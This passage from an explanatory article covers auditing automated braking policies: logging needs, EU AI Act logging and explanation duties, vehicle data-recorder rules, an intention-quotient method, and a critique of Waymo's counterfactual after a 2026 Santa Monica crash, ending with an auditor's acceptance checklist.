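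Mahale expects R6 to be the most demanding requirement, because a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of many thousands. For a braking policy, it adds only one number per decision. If each value takes four bytes, recording the four inputs, the probability, the draw and the action ten times a second takes about 1 megabyte an hour. Camera footage for R9 needs far more space.

A program should take the reported numbers directly from this record. In Mahale's own paper, for example, one of the 42 cells in a table showed 0.0446 instead of 0.1655. The error went unnoticed through two adversarial reviews and four readings, until a script compared the table with the stored results.

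Nobody has tested the specification. Mahale derived it from what the calculations need, no company has tried to comply with it, and the cost estimates come from reasoning rather than measurement. Mahale planned an experiment on whether ordinary logs can be used to identify the steps that caused a decision, but had no live system to run it on. Full compliance would make it possible to trace causes but would not guarantee a correct answer. A hash does not protect against a score that was already false when it was recorded.

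### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging. High-risk systems are either those with uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, or safety-related AI in products that the laws in Annex I already regulate. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred the logging duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date for Annex I systems is 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

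Article 86, the right to an explanation, has applied since 2 August 2026 because the EU did not defer it. It entitles people affected by certain Annex III decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. Mahale points out that for 16 months people can demand an explanation while nobody has to keep the logs that could support one. The right covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but not how the system produced its output. Its force before December 2027 is debatable because the EU deferred the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

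Even when Article 12 applies, it will not guarantee a useful record. As Mahale reads the Act, it sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification. Companies must keep technical documents for ten years but may keep logs for as little as six months. Article 73(6), already in force, requires providers to investigate serious incidents. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. An engineer bound by that rule should therefore use a copy of the system for runs with an input set to zero.

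Almost none of this applies to the brakes of an ordinary car. The EU's vehicle approval laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. For high-risk AI in Section B products, the only parts of the amended Act that apply are Article 6(1) on classification, Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. Provisions on supervised test environments can follow later. A braking policy is not an Annex III use either. A pedestrian hit by the car therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its braking, and Article 12 will not oblige the manufacturer to log the pedestrian score in 2027 or 2028. According to the 2026 regulation, however, the sector laws will "in due course" adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which include the logging duty.

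Until then, vehicle law determines what a carmaker must store. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to carry an event data recorder, and UN Regulation No 160 specifies its contents, including the car's speed and brake use in the seconds before a crash. UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, requires another recorder to log when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. These records show an investigator whether the car was braking and whether the automated system was on. Neither UN regulation requires carmakers to store the detector's score, the probability of braking or the random draw, so an auditor could not use the mandatory data to rerun the policy with one input set to zero.

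Britain's National Physical Laboratory has recommended storing key data streams "in the run-up, during and after an accident", according to Omeiza and Kunze in *Explainability*, guidance published by the University of York. They note that the consultation paper containing this recommendation gave no detailed requirements, and that rules on explaining automated decisions are generally too broad to guide carmakers.

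### When one drive settles nothing

Even a complete record may not answer a question that investigators ask after a crash: was the collision an accident, or was the policy steering towards it? Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a retrospective analysis of intention, built on two quantities:

agency = highest achievable probability of the event − lowest achievable probability

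intention quotient = (probability under the policy − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

"Achievable" covers everything the car could have done in that situation. A quotient near 1 means that the policy did nearly all it could to cause a collision, and a quotient near 0 means that it did nearly all it could to avoid one. "Intention" here means only how close the quotient is to 1 and does not imply that the policy has a mind.

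A single drive can be inconclusive because the car had little influence over the result. Suppose the recorded crash happened on ice, in the two-step example with a score of 0.9 and the lamp off at the start. The probability of a collision is 0.95 if the car never brakes and 0.90 if it brakes at least once, so agency is only 0.05. The original policy would crash with probability 0.906 and the exchanged one with probability 0.930, so one crash provides almost no evidence about which policy was driving.

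Cano Córdoba's method then generates counterfactual traces by varying the circumstances of the recorded drive within set ranges, and adds them to the evidence. On a dry road where braking once always prevents the collision, agency is 1. The intention quotient is 0.126 for the original policy, which is good evidence that it avoids collisions. For the exchanged policy it is 0.591, which is still inconclusive.

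A more helpful variation starts with the lamp already lit, which lowers the exchanged policy's quotient to 0.044. The policy avoids the pedestrian well when it is already braking but badly when it has to start. This pattern, which no single trace would have shown, suggests a design fault, excessive reliance on the lamp, rather than a general tendency to collide.

The analysis needs a model of the surroundings in which someone can calculate the best and worst possible behaviour. The analyst chooses the ranges, so a company could select those too. A high quotient can also have an innocent cause. When the score is 0 throughout, the car can't detect the pedestrian, yet the original policy's quotient on the dry road is still 0.91. Before interpreting a high quotient, an investigator has to check what the car could have detected.

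### Waymo's own counterfactual

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

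Waymo's statement is an individual counterfactual from an interested party. It replaces the driver and keeps the rest of the scene the same, including the approach speed of 17. The method has a published basis, since Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced two peer-reviewed papers on comparing its cars with human drivers, one of them about response times when a crash is imminent. But peer review of a model doesn't verify how it was used for a particular crash. The statement gives one number for the human driver, without a range, inputs or a trace. By comparison, Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash covered 20 versions of the pedestrian's path.

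Rough arithmetic shows how sensitive that number is to the assumed reaction time. Braking with constant force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. With speeds in miles per hour, Waymo's car reduced it by at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the modelled human by 17² − 14² = 93. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the difference equals about 0.3 seconds of reaction time. A human who reacted 0.15 seconds sooner than the model assumes would have hit the child at about 11 miles per hour.

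The approach speed matters even more. At 15 miles per hour, the square of the speed is 225, which is less than 253, so a car braking from the same point with the same force would have stopped before reaching the child. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, places the crash in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mile-per-hour one. The car was therefore under the limit, and approaching 2 miles per hour slower might have prevented the collision.

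Koopman criticizes this choice in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. Waymo's model driver enters the comparison only when the child becomes visible, so the comparison leaves out whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports his view that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into the same question, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

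Waymo's 14 mph estimate may correctly show what faster reactions achieved. It can't show that the car drove as safely as a careful person would have, because such a person might not have been driving at 17 mph. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before emerging. An outsider would also need the model's assumed reaction time and braking force to recompute the estimate.

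### An acceptance checklist

The running example includes three claims: the policy relies heavily on the score in the logged frame, a car that braked there would probably not have braked without the score, and a dead detector raises the collision rate by 8 percentage points. The table applies the checks to the evidence for each claim.

| Check | Evidence in the running example | Result |
|---|---|---|
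| The claim names its quantity | Decision effect, individual counterfactual and outcome effect, each separate | Pass |
| The replacement value has units and a real-world meaning | Raw score 0, "the detector finds nobody", with 0.15 as a second value | Pass |
| The altered inputs occur in practice | 6 of the 20 training frames with a lit lamp had a score of 0 | Pass |
| The auditor can reproduce the numbers | Formula and four logged inputs | Pass for the frame, no traces for the drives |
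| The tested policy is the one in the car | No hash | Missing |
| The policy has no undisclosed inputs | No test | Missing |
| The auditor chose the cases | The engineer chose the frame and the scenes | Fail |
| The log contains keyed draws | Only the fact that the car braked | Report a range |
| The simulator repeats itself | No repeated factual runs and no placebo run | Missing |
| The result holds under a second traffic model | One set of simulations | Missing |
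| The interval allows for scenes from the same drive | 0.4 to 15.6 points | Pass |
| The company submitted every run | 200 scenes, with no list of discarded ones | Missing |

The auditor can accept the first claim for this frame and for the policy the company supplied, because anyone can recompute 0.931 and 0.269. The auditor can accept the second as a range, from 0.711 to 0.785. If the company wants to extend the first claim to the policy in general, the auditor should draw at least 59 frames at random and compare the software in a car with the tested version.

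The auditor should send the collision claim back to the company. The lower end of its interval is only 0.4 points, and simulated pedestrians who don't react to the car could easily account for a difference that small. The company would have to repeat the 200 scenes with a second traffic model, run each factual drive twice, and hand over all the traces with their random keys. If it never stored the keys, it would also have to rerun the original scenes.
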